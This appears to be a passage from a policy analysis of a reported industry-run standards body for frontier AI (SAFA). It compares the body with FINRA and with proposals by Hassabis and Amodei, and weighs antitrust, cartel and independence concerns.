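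The plan got as far as a draft executive order. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (Wallstreetcn, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. It adds that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they are compatible, since opposition from two such prominent executives could easily have cost the draft its support.

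On 12 September, Amodei called for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. The next day, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had begun discussions before he spoke. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

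### SAFA as reported

OpenAI's statement is the strongest evidence that the project exists. Nearly everything else about it, including the name, comes from anonymous sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September. They said the companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The name was still tentative when Stan wrote about the plan on 28 September.

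According to Wallstreetcn's summary, SAFA would have four main tasks:

- support testing by third parties before a model's release;
- set standards for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how developers should carry out the safety commitments they have already made voluntarily;
- set the qualifications for independent auditors.

SAFA would also decide which models were advanced enough to need evaluation. The standards would be voluntary, according to now財經's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, a Hong Kong report that also cites unnamed sources. Stan reports that nobody has specified what enforcement powers SAFA would have.

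| | FINRA | Hassabis's plan | Amodei's plan | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government's role | SEC supervises | Federal oversight | Government decides | None |
| Taking part | Compulsory | Voluntary, then compulsory | Compulsory above a threshold | Voluntary |
| Who tests or inspects | FINRA's staff | The new body, with federal agencies | A government agency or authorised private testers | Third parties; SAFA's own role undecided |
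| Strongest sanction | Exclusion from the market | Eventually, no US release | Release blocked or reversed | None known |

The working group had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted SAFA to add more. Their doubt is reasonable, since Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, and CAISI's $10 million appropriation would pay for about ten of them and nothing else. An industry body could hire 50. But it would lack CAISI's connections to weapons scientists and intelligence agencies, and a developer might have to satisfy two sets of testers in the same few weeks before a launch.

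The simplest division would leave national security tests to CAISI and have SAFA approve auditors and set common reporting rules. SAFA's work would fill gaps, since the Forum has found that no technical standards exist for third-party assessments, and it stays out of mandatory incident reporting.

It is less obvious why the three companies need a new organisation for this, since they all belong to the Forum, which already has a mandate to support the development of standards. One possible reason is that SAFA, as Wallstreetcn describes it, would have more capacity to act and could take a direct part in tests. Another is that Meta has a seat on the Forum's board, and Zuckerberg opposed the federal plan. Three companies that broadly agree can move faster than six that don't, though fewer developers would support their standards at first. One person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical,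 saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another institution.

The reported candidates for SAFA's leadership include Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; and Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, were under consideration as scientific advisers. The working group had not approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano also illustrate how few independent experts there are. Barnes might help set the qualifications for auditors in METR's own field, and Christiano has ties to both a developer and the government's testers.

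### What disappears with the overseer

FINRA's members obey it mainly because the law requires them to. A developer that disliked SAFA's standards could leave SAFA, and the only certain consequence would be bad publicity. Developers might still face pressure to comply if insurers, banks or government buyers began to ask for audits by SAFA-approved auditors, since a developer without such an audit would lose business. That could take years, and it would work best for products sold to cautious customers.

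An overseer also gives a self-regulatory organisation a reason to keep its rules up to date. Thomas argues that without pressure, such a body does best to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. He proposes a supervisor that can demand a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the response is inadequate. SAFA would face a vaguer threat. Its founders know the government can act suddenly, since it shut down Anthropic's best models in June, but they can't tell which weakness in their standards would prompt it to act again.

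Thomas also expects members to want enforcement, because each has an interest in seeing its rivals examined. This is plausible if there are many members. But with only three founders, each company would know that the other two could soon be judging its own model, which gives all three a reason to be lenient.

Competition law is another difficulty. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an academic study of self-regulation, treats antitrust as the main legal limit on what private AI regulators can do. Publishing a common method for testing models is fairly safe. It would be riskier for three competitors to agree to hold back any model that failed the test, and riskier still to agree to slow development, as Hassabis suggested his body might arrange. Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for safety coordination, with a government agency in charge. SAFA would have to operate without that exception,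 which may help explain why its reported tasks are mostly about standards.

A private body also can't bind developers that haven't joined. Hassabis wanted his tests to apply to frontier models from every country. A regulator with legal authority could stop American cloud companies from offering a Chinese model that had not passed, while SAFA could only invite the model's developer to join.

### The charge of a cartel

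Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, attacked the big developers' plans on 13 September, before the details of SAFA came out. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* he agreed that AI needs guardrails but called the companies "a cartel by any other name", because they wanted to write the rules for everyone else and decide how fast the technology should advance.

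Gomez's main precedent is credit ratings. In 1975 the SEC gave three firms special status as bond raters, without publishing criteria that would let others earn it. Bond issuers paid for the ratings. According to Gomez, there were still only three such firms 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. His other example is a 1985 European antitrust exemption, which carmakers obtained by arguing that only they could judge who was qualified to sell and repair complex vehicles.

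In both cases a government gave the incumbents their privilege, and SAFA would have no such privilege. The precedents therefore fit the federal plan better than its replacement. But an overseer can also protect outsiders, for instance by deciding who has to follow the rules and who gets to write them. Thomas, who supports self-regulation, wants the supervisor to set the membership threshold because established companies would be tempted to set it to suit themselves, but SAFA would reportedly set its own.

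A threshold set to suit the founders could hurt competitors in two ways. A low threshold would make small developers pay for audits that the founders could easily afford. A $2 million audit would take 0.01% of annual revenue at a company with sales of $20 billion, but 2% at one with sales of $100 million. A high threshold would spare small developers this cost but might leave them no say in rules that would apply to them later. Wallstreetcn's account points towards the second problem. The first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, but the standards could cover them once their models were capable enough.

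Hassabis's plan partly answered this by exempting weaker models and giving open-source developers a place on the board. Thomas adds that taking part would cost little compared with training a frontier model. That is a good argument for a startup that trains one from scratch, but a weaker one for a company that adapts somebody else's open model and has to show that the result is safe.

Gomez has his own interests, since Cohere competes with all three companies and releases models with open weights. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that Cohere signed an open letter Huang organised in support of such models. The word "cartel" is also too strong for a shared test, which by itself doesn't restrict what anyone can sell. It would be a much better description of a private agreement among the three to slow down.

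### Conditions for a trustworthy body

Some former officials who liked the FINRA idea still thought its design needed a lot of work. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 23 July), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy called a FINRA-style body under the SEC a potentially reasonable answer. Nguyen had been the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi NIST's chief AI adviser. Like Gomez, they compared companies that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers that pay for their own ratings. They doubted that a majority of public governors was enough protection, because those governors may gradually acquire conflicts of interest too.

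Their solution is to divide the work. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Companies would fund shared testing tools, and organisations with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. SAFA would break the first condition from the start, because three developers are designing the body that would write the standards. The developers could partly fix this by having an independent panel with philanthropic funding write them instead. Writing standards needs far less computing power than testing models, so the funding required might be manageable.

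SAFA could meet other conditions without a government overseer. Nguyen and her co-authors want companies to commit money and access together for several years, including to models they use only internally, so that they can't quietly withdraw either. SAFA could write that into a contract. It could also reserve seats for public interest groups and acknowledge that its early results were provisional.

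The conditions on national security are harder to meet. An organisation with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies, and some of its findings would be dangerous. Nguyen and her co-authors want a small group of intelligence staff to help improve the tests, and clear rules from the first day about what to publish, what to tell only the developer and what to classify. A private body can protect a company's secrets but can't classify documents or give its staff security clearances, so SAFA would need the government's help with the tests where a mistake could kill the most people.

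### Lessons from finance and the supporters' replies

The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, objected to self-regulation twice in September. *Fear Itself* (Wilkins, 2026) argued that AI safety requires democratic oversight, with workers and civil society taking part. Nine days later, on the eve of the SAFA report, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...* (Steele, 2026) drew on the history of finance to argue that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

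SAFA's reported tasks would suit a narrow role. For example, a public regulator could reasonably let a private body decide what training auditors need. But the SEC oversees FINRA's regulation of brokers, while the United States has no regulator with general authority over frontier models. Without one, SAFA's standards could become the main check on its founders' models. FINRA's record strengthens Steele's argument, because FINRA has struggled to punish its largest members even with legal powers and a government supervisor.

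Supporters first reply that the alternative is too slow. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI moves much faster than federal rulemaking. Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory create an agency with high salaries, industry funding and quick procedures, but says it has never done so, though it has repeatedly given those advantages to self-regulatory organisations. Even without an overseer, SAFA could hire well and revise a test within weeks.

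*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* responds to the fear of industry capture by arguing that technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that a supervised body would replace this with a formal, public process in which the government and outsiders have a role. This argument is harder to apply to SAFA, which has so far been a private working group whose plans became known through leaks. SAFA could publish drafts and invite comments as NIST does, but nobody could make it respond to them.

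Thomas describes a way to restore some supervision without waiting for Congress. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government organise industry for national security, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. The developers' body would write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI for approval, and federal agencies would buy only from companies that followed them. This arrangement would settle much of how SAFA and CAISI divide their work, and give developers a financial reason to comply. It would also require CAISI to have enough staff and authority to reject the industry's draft.
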